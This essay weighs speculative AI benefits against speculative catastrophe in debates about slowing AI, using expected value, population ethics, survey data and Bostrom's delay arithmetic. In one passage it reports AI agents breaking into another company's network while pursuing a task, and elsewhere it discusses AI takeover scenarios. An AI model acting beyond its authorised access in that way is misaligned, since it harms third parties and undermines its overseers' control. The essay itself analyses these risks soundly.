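# Weighing speculative AI benefits against speculative AI catastrophes in policy argument

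## What the dispute is about

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than today's systems, and people disagree about whether governments should make them slow down. Some think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. Others think it could cure most diseases and perhaps halt ageing. Both claims are speculative because they rest on argument and judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

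AI-risk advocates argue that AI could cause extinction or permanent loss of human control and that policy should address these risks now. Accelerationists want fast development because they think delay would lead to avoidable deaths and lower welfare. They complain that AI-risk advocates act on a small chance of extinction while ignoring the chance of enormous benefits, which accelerationists consider no more speculative.

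*What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that groups such as Pause AI have asked why people don't hold off building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across intellectual work) until they are far more confident that it is safe. *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (Axios, 2023) describes a debate that often splits between people who want AI development paused or heavily restricted and optimists who oppose limits. Many writers stand somewhere between, and some who favour speed would still accept a delay if it improved safety enough.

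The argument is older than the current systems:

- Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each year of delay in advanced technology forfeits an immense amount of good, but that lowering the risk of losing the future altogether matters far more.
- In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called developing AI a moral obligation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), and in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives".
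- Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted only the interests of existing people and concluded that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.
- In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who run two of the leading AI companies, called for a slower pace, while President Trump warned, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge.

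### Expected value

Much of the dispute uses one piece of arithmetic. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take two medical programmes that cost the same:

- The first saves 100 people for certain: 1 × 100 = 100 lives.
- The second has a 1% chance of saving 20,000 people and otherwise saves nobody: 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives.

The second programme has twice the expected value, although it will fail 99 times out of 100. Someone who decides by expected value alone will choose it.

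A small chance of extinction weighs so much because it is multiplied by the number of people who would die. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Accelerationists can do the same calculation for benefits, and a 1% chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected lives saved. The calculation gives equal weight to avoiding harm and gaining benefits, so anyone who wants to weigh the two differently has to give a further reason.

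The result of an expected-value calculation also depends on the probabilities people put into it, and for speculative events these are judgements. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is Bostrom's opening example, regard doom from superintelligence as almost certain. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends developing AI quickly for the sake of the billions of people alive today, and thinks the probability of extinction directly caused by AI is very low. These writers could agree on how to do the calculation and still recommend opposite policies because their probabilities differ.

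### Whose lives go into the sum

The other input is value, and philosophers disagree about how much the lives of people who do not yet exist should count. On the total view, the lives of possible future people count as much as present lives. On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would have a happy life. On the total view, the world is better if they have the child. On the person-affecting view, nobody loses anything if they do not, because the child who would have benefited never exists.

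Human extinction is a much greater loss on the total view than on the person-affecting view. On the person-affecting view, it is bad because it takes away the remaining years of everyone alive. Using Bostrom's 2003 figure of perhaps 40 years each on average, that comes to 320 billion years of life for eight billion people. On the total view, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom estimated that the galaxies in our neighbourhood have room for about 10²³ biological humans, more than ten trillion for each person now living.

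Each view has a consequence that its critics find hard to accept. On the total view, the eight billion people now alive carry almost no weight beside 10²³ future people, so a planner who followed it strictly would sacrifice nearly all of the living for a tiny improvement in the odds of a large future. The problem for the person-affecting view is that policies change who is born. Bostrom points out that a policy with significant effects on the future will typically lead to different children being conceived, so hardly any future person is better or worse off because of it. On this view, a generation that left a poisoned planet to the people of 2200 would have wronged almost none of them.

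Bostrom's conclusions depended on which view he reasoned from. In 2003, using the total view, he held that safety should always take priority over speed when they conflict. In 2026, using the person-affecting view, he favoured moving quickly towards AGI under many settings of his models, with a brief pause before full deployment.

These views alone do not separate the two camps, though. Barnett argues that nobody can predict the effects of an AI policy over billions of years, just as nobody claims such foresight about housing rules or wars. His case does not rest on the claim that future people lack value, so a person who fully accepts the total view could agree with him.

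### What "benefit" can mean

When accelerationists speak of what a delay would cost, they may have any of three quite different goods in mind.

The most modest benefits are gains from AI that exists today. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, gives medical examples in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026): programs that find breast cancer in mammograms, predict whether a new drug will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Tunguz (2026), in *What AI did in the last two weeks*, cites a randomised trial at Harvard with 194 participants, in which the median learning gain with an AI tutor was more than double that of an active-learning class. Researchers can measure these gains, so they are not speculative in the sense used here. Delaying superintelligence need not take them away, although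 a broad enough restriction on AI could.

The radical gains that superintelligence might bring have no precedent. Bostrom describes cures for all diseases and therapies that would return the old and sick to youthful vigour, and he calculates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live for about 1,400 years on average. Andreessen's list of things AI might make possible runs from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. The current death toll, by contrast, is on record. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and OpenAI attributes 74 percent of deaths to cancer, heart disease, diabetes and other noncommunicable conditions. Whether superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths, and how soon, is still disputed.

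Javorsky argues that a lack of intelligence is not what limits medicine, because medical knowledge has grown very fast while the number of newly approved therapies has stayed flat. She sees experiments, data and funding as scarcer. Her institute is among the groups that question building superintelligence at all, so she is not neutral, but her objection is serious. Barnett accepts much of her premise. In the discussion under his essay, he observes that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that research alone could not create. But he concludes that specialised medical AI will not be enough to reverse ageing, and that general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work will be needed to build everything around the discovery. He adds that the same generality makes such systems dangerous.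 If he is right, the radical gains will require building the hazardous technology.

The last benefit is a vast long-term future in which descendants of present humans, or of their machines, settle other star systems over millions or billions of years. Almost none of the people who would enjoy it exist yet, so on the person-affecting view it matters mainly if some people now alive live long enough to share in it. A delay of a few years would postpone this future, but extinction could prevent it entirely.

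The dispute becomes confused when a speaker argues for one benefit with evidence for another. Javorsky complains that the promise of a cure for cancer gets its credibility from small, specialised tools that already work. She has a point, since success at reading mammograms is weak evidence that a general superintelligence would reverse ageing. AI-risk advocates can make the same mistake in reverse when they say that society can pause superintelligence and keep the benefits of AI. They usually mean the ordinary benefits, so they have not yet answered accelerationists who were talking about the radical ones.

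### What "catastrophe" can mean

The word "catastrophe" covers a similar range. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The clearest case is extinction that leaves nothing behind. For example, a large enough asteroid might kill every human and end the chance that complex life would evolve again and spread.

AI takeover may differ from an asteroid strike because the AI would survive. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He argues that if AI systems killed all humans, they would presumably build their own civilisation, which might spread through the galaxy. For the eight billion people now alive, this would be as bad as the asteroid, so the two outcomes are much the same on the person-affecting view. On the total view they could differ greatly, because if the successors had lives worth living, much of the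 value of the long-term future would survive without humans.

One of the main disagreements is whether AIs would have such lives. Some AI-risk advocates reply that machines would lack consciousness, so a galaxy full of them would contain no welfare. Barnett thinks this reply assumes, without justification, that only biological brains can produce anything of moral value. *The standard case for delaying AI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the usual argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species, not on impartial concern for welfare. An AI-risk advocate can accept this preference and say that humanity's survival matters in itself, but must then give up the claim that an impartial calculation alone settles the question. In another form of takeover, humans survive under permanent AI control, and the loss depends on how the AI treats them.

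Lesser disasters would kill many people or damage many societies but leave survivors able to recover. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and a major war set off by competition over AI. AI well short of superintelligence could cause these, so postponing superintelligence does not remove them. Bostrom treats them as a reason to keep a pause short once such AI exists. Evidence is also easiest to gather for these disasters. For example, a company can document an AI system that broke into a computer network. Such a case bears on the fear that AI will end humanity, but getting from one to the other is a long step that needs its own argument, as does the step from mammograms to a cure for ageing.

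### A two-year wait

The arguments can be compared using a single hypothetical case, in which a government controls the launch of the first superintelligence and can launch it now or in two years.

In a simplified example, launching an advanced AI system now has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the launch goes well, disease and ageing stop killing the people then alive. Waiting two years gives researchers time to make the system safer, which lowers the risk by *r* percentage points, to 10 − *r* percent. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the present rate. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, about 124 million people die during the wait. These deaths are the opportunity cost of delay, the good that people lose because a benefit arrives later than it could have.

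How large must *r* be to justify the wait?

If *r* is zero, the government has let people die and gained nothing. If *r* is 10, it has removed the whole danger but lost 124 million lives. The break-even point is somewhere in between, though people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about where.

The case assumes that a launch today would save all of the 124 million. Real cures would take years to reach everyone, so this assumption favours speed. The case also leaves out wars, pandemics and other dangers that might strike during the wait, which favours delay. The 10% is an assumption too. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it far too low, and Barnett would call it far too high.

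Barnett does agree that the question has this form. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The first delay cuts the risk by an average of ten points a year, and the second by a tenth of a point. At those rates, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk by 20 points, twice the entire risk in the example, to match the one he accepts, and by only 0.2 points to match the one he refuses. Almost every possible value of *r* falls between the two.

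## The charge that AI-risk advocates apply two standards

To judge the two-year wait, the government needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how many deaths a successful launch would prevent. Accelerationists accuse AI-risk advocates of taking the first estimate seriously and dismissing the second. If the accusation is true, AI-risk advocates have biased the comparison before anyone argues about *r*.

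### What accelerationists have said

Marc Andreessen comes close to making the charge in his two essays of 2023. In the first, from June, he compared the fear of AI with the myth of Prometheus and with *Frankenstein*, and wrote that such mythology "ignores the far greater upside" of most, perhaps all, new technologies. His example was fire, which can burn down cities but also made civilisation possible. He also objected that AI-risk advocates go from the fact that nobody can rule out a catastrophe to a precautionary stance that might require violence. He was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposals that year to bomb data centres that break the rules.

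In the manifesto he published that October, Andreessen framed the complaint in terms of deaths. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together. He called deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as Jones (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*. He also listed "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names under which, he believes, a campaign has demoralised society for six decades (404 Media, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*).

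Andreessen accuses AI-risk advocates of overlooking benefits and of causing deaths through delay. He does not accuse them of demanding stricter evidence for cures than for extinction, and he does not compare a small chance of extinction with a small chance of utopia. An accelerationist could build either of those arguments from his complaint.

### Three versions of the charge

Written out as premises, the charge becomes three separate arguments, and a person can be guilty under one of them and innocent under the others. The first is about evidence:

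1. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so claims about what one would do, good or bad, rest on argument.
2. AI-risk advocates treat argument as enough reason to act when the claim is that AI could kill everyone.
3. When the claim is that AI could cure ageing, they ask for more, such as trial results or a detailed route to the cure.
4. Nothing about the two claims justifies asking for more in one case than in the other.
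5. Therefore AI-risk advocates hold benefits to a stricter standard of evidence than harms.

Some people do fit premise 3. Javorsky, for example, reasonably asks where the experiments, data and funding for a cancer cure would come from. An accelerationist may likewise ask where a hostile AI would get the laboratories, materials and human help it would need to kill eight billion people, and an AI-risk advocate should have an answer.

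Premise 4 is open to challenge, because people reasonably act on thinner evidence when one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other. A family leaves the house when the smoke alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false. The family would readily admit that it has little evidence of a fire, but it leaves because a fire could do so much harm. An AI-risk advocate who reasons like this should likewise admit that the evidence is thin, and then defend the claim that the stakes are unequal.

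The second version is about multiplication:

1. If a small chance of losing eight billion lives can justify a costly policy, so can a small chance of saving eight billion lives.
2. AI-risk advocates multiply a small chance of extinction by the number of people who would die, and conclude that governments should slow AI down.
3. They do not multiply the small chance of radical cures by the number of people who would live.
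4. Therefore they use expected value only when it favours delay.

Anyone who decides by expected value alone has to accept premise 1. Premise 3 is false of some leading figures. In his 2003 argument, for example, Bostrom counted both the gains from early technology and the possible loss, though he may have been wrong about their sizes.

Premise 2 depends on the word "small". Critics often compare the case for AI safety to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger claims, without evidence, that something unimaginably bad will happen unless you hand over five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but a tiny chance of a vast enough harm outweighs five dollars. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, calls the comparison a straw man, because no major AI safety advocate has said that the probability of AGI doesn't matter. He also points out that the logic would be the same if the mugger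 promised a utopia instead of threatening a disaster. Speyer belongs to the community that worries about AI, so he is not accusing it of a double standard here, but the second version depends on the symmetry he describes.

The third version is about counting the dead:

1. In a policy calculation, a death counts the same whether AI causes it or AI would have prevented it.
2. AI-risk advocates count the deaths that an early launch might cause.
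3. They leave out the deaths that continue during a delay.
4. Therefore their totals are too favourable to delay.

Premise 1 is a moral claim that many people reject. Premise 3 is a factual claim that anyone can check against a particular AI-risk advocate's writing. Amodei of Anthropic talks about the dangers so much that some people take him for a pessimist. Yet he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how radical the benefits could be and how bad the risks could be. He gave several reasons for having said less about the benefits. One was that market forces will bring most of them anyway, whereas human choices can greatly change the risks. Another was that an AI company's praise of AI sounds like propaganda.

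Someone can talk mostly about risk for these reasons and still count the benefits in full. But the first reason does not apply to a law that postpones superintelligence by two years. Such a law changes when the cures arrive, so its supporters cannot assume the market will deliver the benefits regardless, and they have to count the deaths during the delay. Amodei, who now wants a slower pace, has to count them too.

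### The same test for the accelerationists

In his June essay, Andreessen asked AI-risk advocates what hypothesis they could test, what result would prove it wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and has no goals.

His own claims do badly on these questions. Researchers could test whether a particular program saves lives, for example by comparing hospitals that use it to read mammograms with hospitals that do not. Nobody can run that comparison for a future AI that cures all diseases, or observe the deaths it would have prevented if a government had not slowed it down. Whether the debate excludes untestable claims or admits them when they are carefully argued, the same rule must apply to extinction and to the lives supposedly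 lost by delaying superintelligence.

Fortune (2023) put the mirror charge in one line, asking about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end".

Andreessen's answer is the historical record. He estimates that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years, and he expects AI to continue the trend. That record supports the modest claim that AI will bring many gains, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI will cure all diseases, which no technology has come near doing. The record also includes many technologies that have done great harm, as Andreessen concedes. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay critically, complains that it describes human intelligence as if science had never produced "instruments of destruction". Jacobs is not an AI-risk advocate, and he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone.

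Jacobs also noticed that the essay describes AI inconsistently. Early on it is a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but a few pages later it is only code and cannot want anything. A defender could sensibly reply that the tutor merely behaves patiently and feels nothing, but this undercuts the category-error argument, because an AI that can behave helpfully without compassion can presumably also behave dangerously without malice.

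In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These agents were no more alive than the programs of 2023, so the break-in shows that AI can cause harm nobody asked for without being alive. It was very far from extinction, and it is weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

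Andreessen also seems to drop his objection to speculative danger when the danger is a reason to move faster. He writes that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it, and he wants the United States to drive AI into its economy as fast as it can to prevent this. He gives no probability for that outcome and no test that could show he is wrong.

This criticism applies to one prominent writer, but other accelerationists can fairly say that it does not apply to them. Barnett accounts for the risk of extinction and says how much delay he would accept to reduce it. Bostrom's 2026 models all include a probability of catastrophe.

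### A premise that both sides share

If an AI-risk advocate dismisses a cure for ageing as science fiction because superintelligence may never exist, the same doubt applies to an AI takeover. An AI that could defeat all of humanity would need extraordinary scientific ability, which it could probably also use to transform medicine.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She expects that if AI research begins to speed itself up, the resulting systems could very quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower human civilisation. It would be odd to believe this and also believe they could not help much with new drugs.

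Some algebra makes the point exact. Let *s* be the probability that someone builds superintelligence. Let *g* be the probability that it goes extremely well if someone builds it, and *b* the probability that it ends in catastrophe if someone builds it. Write *G* for the lives it would save in the good case and *L* for the lives lost in the bad one. The expected value of letting development go ahead is then:

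*s* × (*g* × *G* − *b* × *L*)

Everything inside the brackets assumes that superintelligence exists, and *s* multiplies the whole of it. If *G* and *L* are both eight billion lives, *g* is 60% and *b* is 10%, the brackets come to 4.8 billion − 0.8 billion = 4 billion. The expected value is then 2 billion lives if *s* is 50%, and 40 million if *s* is 1%. If *g* and *b* were swapped, both totals would be negative. Changing *s* therefore affects the size of the expected value but not whether it is positive or negative.

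This matters when the evidence about *s* is poor. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR reported in November 2026 that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary. A reader who therefore doubts that superintelligence is near has a reason to expect both the cures and the catastrophe later, but no reason to dismiss only one of them.

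The probability of superintelligence, *s*, does not cancel out if a rule is broad enough to also delay benefits that don't need superintelligence. Imagine a rule that is certain to cause one million deaths by slowing ordinary medical AI, but saves ten million expected lives if superintelligence arrives. On net, it saves *s* × 10 million − 1 million lives. It saves four million lives if *s* is 50% and loses half a million if *s* is 5%, and it breaks even at 10%. A rule that restricted only superintelligence projects would not have this problem, so it matters a lot whether a proposal would also slow medical AI. Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously proposing to slow medical AI.

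It may also take less ability to kill people than to cure them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer featured in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), lists ways an AI might do enormous damage: talking people into chaos, designing viruses, and launching cyberattacks. A treatment for ageing would need years of clinical trials and then factories and clinics, while a virus does not have to pass a trial. If there is a 50% chance of AI that can kill people in these ways and only a 30% chance of AI that can cure ageing, *s* has a different value on each side of the sum and does not cancel. The difference could also go the other way, if specialised systems under close supervision could transform medicine without ever being in a position to take control.

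Even where *s* cancels, the comparison still depends on *g* and *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares put *b* close to 100%, which leaves *g* close to zero, while Barnett puts *b* very low. The shared premise rules out one lazy argument on each side but does not settle the main disagreement.

### Are the probabilities small?

The charge usually assumes that AI-risk advocates are acting on a small chance. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about this since 2016. One of its questions concerns "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents suppose that such AI exists and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because the question assumes that the AI exists,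 the answers are estimates of something like *g* and *b* and leave out *s*.

In the 2016 round, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to the extremely good outcome and 5% to the extremely bad one. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, or about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Most people in these groups evidently saw no conflict in considering both outcomes possible.

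However, the good end of the scale includes outcomes far less extreme than extinction, which is at the bad end. Rapid growth in human flourishing could mean a long economic boom with better medicine, which falls far short of ending death from ageing. So the 20% figure probably overstates the chance that researchers would give to the radical benefits in Bostrom's calculations.

The latest round is newer in publication than in data. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The details are in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian business outlet. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances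 cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

- The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023.
- Pooling three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents, gave a mean of 18.2%.
- In the pooled answers, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. This question does not assume that superintelligence will exist, so a researcher's doubts about that should already have lowered their answer. It covers permanent loss of power as well as death, so the 10% median is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

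Other polls are harder to compare. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave about a one in three chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, but many bad outcomes fall short of extinction. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected a fairly or very good long-run effect on humanity and 9.7% (ten people) expected an extremely bad one. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so a researcher who thought the future would probably be good but saw a 20% chance of extinction would be counted as an optimist.

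Some people who work on the problem give higher figures, or similar figures for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Hinton said that month that 10% over that period did not seem unreasonable to him.

High estimates of the risk do not determine what to do about it. In the 2024 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. These researchers largely agree that the danger is more than negligible but split almost evenly over speed, so some of them must give the benefits a lot of weight.

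### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer can count past cases, and an astronomer estimating the chance of an asteroid strike can use a well-tested physical model. Without either, a forecaster can only report a personal judgement, and they argue that all estimates of extinction from AI are of this kind. A good record on ordinary questions does not help much, because those questions give no practice at predicting events that have never happened. If one expert says 1%, another says 0.1%, and no catastrophe occurs, nobody can tell from this which of them was right.

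They do not conclude that the risk is zero. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible.

The AI Impacts results lend them some support. The 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the date when every occupation could be automated. Different definitions may explain part of this 56-year gap, but it seems too large to come from wording alone. In the 2023 round, individual researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from 0% to 100%.

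As a partial reply, AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians in 2023, three at 5% and one at 10%. This is good evidence that the median does not just reflect the question's wording, but not that it is correct, since thousands of people can share a mistaken view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' agreement adds little support, because they learn from what people have written, presumably including discussions of these surveys, so their answers are not independent evidence.

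Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies just as well to the radical benefits. Nobody has seen a superintelligence do biology, and nobody has a tested model of how quickly one would cure ageing. The evidence consists of expectations. OpenAI, which sells AI, asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). These were forecasts, and nobody measured whether any discovery had come sooner.

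The critique applies to speculative effects, whether benefits or harms, but not to measured ones. It therefore does not apply to trials of a mammogram program or to a documented break-in by AI agents. An accelerationist who uses it to dismiss a 10% chance of extinction also has to dismiss the 124 million lives in the two-year case, because that figure assumes a superintelligence that ends disease.

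I think a government cannot avoid making a bet, because if it permits a launch, it is acting as though the risk is tolerable, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. But that doesn't make the figures any better. If an honest range for the risk runs from 0.1% to 50%, the best choice in the two-year case depends on where in that range the true risk falls. A rough range can still answer a rough question, such as whether the risk is bigger than one in 10,000.

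### Thresholds for ignoring a probability

That question matters because some philosophers think people should treat very small probabilities as zero. This rule, called probability discounting, dismisses the threat made by Pascal's mugger because it is less likely than any sensible threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. He took this to be about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, a risk such men do not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), set his own threshold at around one in two quadrillion, some 200 billion times lower.

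The survey answers are far above both thresholds. A 10% chance is 1,000 times Buffon's figure, and the 20% that researchers gave to extremely good outcomes is 2,000 times it. Even a risk of 0.1%, which most AI-risk advocates would call far too low, is ten times his figure. At these probabilities, a person who follows the rule counts both extinction and the benefits, so the rule cannot explain counting only one.

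The choice of threshold for ignoring small probabilities matters to people who think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose someone puts the chance at one in a million. The expected toll is still 8,000 deaths among eight billion people. Buffon's threshold would exclude this risk, but Monton's much lower one would not. Whether Buffon's threshold also excludes the benefits depends on why the person's estimate is so low. If they think superintelligence itself is nearly impossible, the radical cures fall below the threshold too. If they think superintelligence is likely but easy to control, the threshold excludes the catastrophe but not the cures. That asymmetry comes from the person's beliefs, since the same threshold applies to both.

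Speyer puts the probability of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and he still thinks it worth wearing a seatbelt. By Buffon's rule, the risk on each journey counts for nothing. Over 50,000 journeys, however, the risk comes to about one in 2,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. So the answer depends on whether one considers the journeys separately or together, which the rule doesn't specify.

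Individual AI laws raise the same difficulty. Suppose a reporting requirement lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.995%. That is a reduction of one in 20,000, worth 400,000 expected lives. If the threshold applies to changes in probability, Buffon would count this benefit as nothing. If the law also delayed a successful launch by one day, up to 170,000 people would die in that day, and their deaths would still count because they are likely. In this case, discounting does favour speed. A supporter of the law can answer that governments pass many such rules, which together may lower the risk by whole percentage points, just as repeated journeys add up to a real chance of a crash.

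The tiny probabilities in this dispute more often concern the size of the future. A person might give extinction a 10% chance, but give less than a one in 10,000 chance to 10²³ people one day living among the galaxies. Discounting the smaller probability would remove those 10²³ people from the case for caution and interstellar settlement from Andreessen's case for speed. Both sides would then be arguing about the eight billion people alive now.

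Speyer applies the point to people on his own side who think humanity has almost no chance of survival. If the chance is that small, he writes, then appealing to how bright the future could be is just another Pascalian fallacy. This would require a chance far below 1%, since 1% is still 100 times Buffon's threshold.

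## Delaying benefits compared with losing the whole future

AI-risk advocates who count the far future can answer the charge of a double standard by pointing out that delay postpones the benefits of superintelligence, whereas extinction eliminates them. Someone can therefore fully value every benefit accelerationists list and still prefer caution. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, though the first half of it supports moving faster.

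### From ten trillion lives a second to ten million years

Bostrom began with the good that is lost while most of the universe stays empty. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars. He assumes that each star could support ten billion people on average, which gives 10²³ people alive at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, or about 3.2 billion seconds, every second of delay prevents around 30 trillion lives. Bostrom gives the figure as more than ten trillion.

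He meant this as a low estimate, because it includes only people with biological bodies. Another of his estimates included simulated human minds running on computers powered by stars. He assumed that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating one brain would take 10¹⁷, and he arrived at about 10²⁹ potential lives lost per second of delay. He thought the exact numbers mattered less than their huge size.

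So far the argument favours speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. Bostrom remarked that few other philanthropic causes could match that.

Bostrom then pointed out that the same reasoning applies to the value of the whole future. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay therefore loses a small fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He wrote that "Minimize existential risk!" sums up the task for someone who wants to maximise total welfare.

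The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up, so a good life counts just as much however many others exist. Bostrom thought it would be enough for a significant part of what matters to add up in this way.

### The break-even delay

The rule behind the ten million years takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a successful launch opens a future that lasts until a fixed date *T* years from now and has the same value every year. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at launch, and suppose that waiting *D* years cuts this risk by Δp. Measured in good years:

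- launching now is worth (1 − *p*) × *T*
- waiting is worth (1 − *p* + Δp) × (*T* − *D*)

These are equal when *D* = Δp × *T* ÷ (1 − *p* + Δp). If a launch would probably succeed, the divisor is close to 1, and a simpler rule is accurate enough:

longest worthwhile delay ≈ Δp × *T*

If *T* is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, this gives 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. If the launch risk starts at 10%, the exact formula gives about 11 million years.

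Under the rule, the government should wait two years if doing so lowers the launch risk by about two in a billion (2 ÷ 1,000,000,000) or more, for example from 10% to 9.9999998%.

The 124 million people who die during the two-year delay hardly affect this result. On Bostrom's low estimate, the delay forfeits about 6 × 10²⁰ potential lives, trillions of times as many, while cutting the risk by one percentage point saves about 3 × 10²⁷. Almost all the people counted on either side do not exist yet, so an accelerationist who appeals to present deaths is using a different moral view from the one Bostrom used here, though not necessarily a worse one.

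AI-risk advocates have a principled reason to weigh catastrophe more heavily than delay. A lost year of good life counts the same whether a pause or extinction causes the loss, and extinction causes the loss of far more years. But this argument depends on the total view, because on the person-affecting view *T* shrinks from a billion years to the lifetimes of people now alive.

Even some people who accept the total view may find the rule too strong. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, Vasco Grilo guesses that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. If he is right and AI accounts for all of that risk, the gains from a two-year delay would equal the losses if the delay removed a fiftieth of the risk, or one in 500 million. Anyone who follows Buffon's threshold would treat such a change as zero, but someone who follows Monton's would have to count it.

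### Whether a delay costs anything

The rule assumes that civilisation ends on a fixed date, so each year of delay takes a good year off the total. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of humanity in each year as a curve, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Delaying progress moves the curve to the right.

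Suppose the present is worth 1 unit a year, and a mature civilisation will be worth 100 units a year until the sun burns out. If progress stalls for a year, humanity spends one more year at 1 unit and one fewer at 100, so it loses 99 units. That loss is the same whether the mature period lasts a million years or a billion, but the loss from extinction grows in proportion to the length of that period. This is why the rule allows very long delays.

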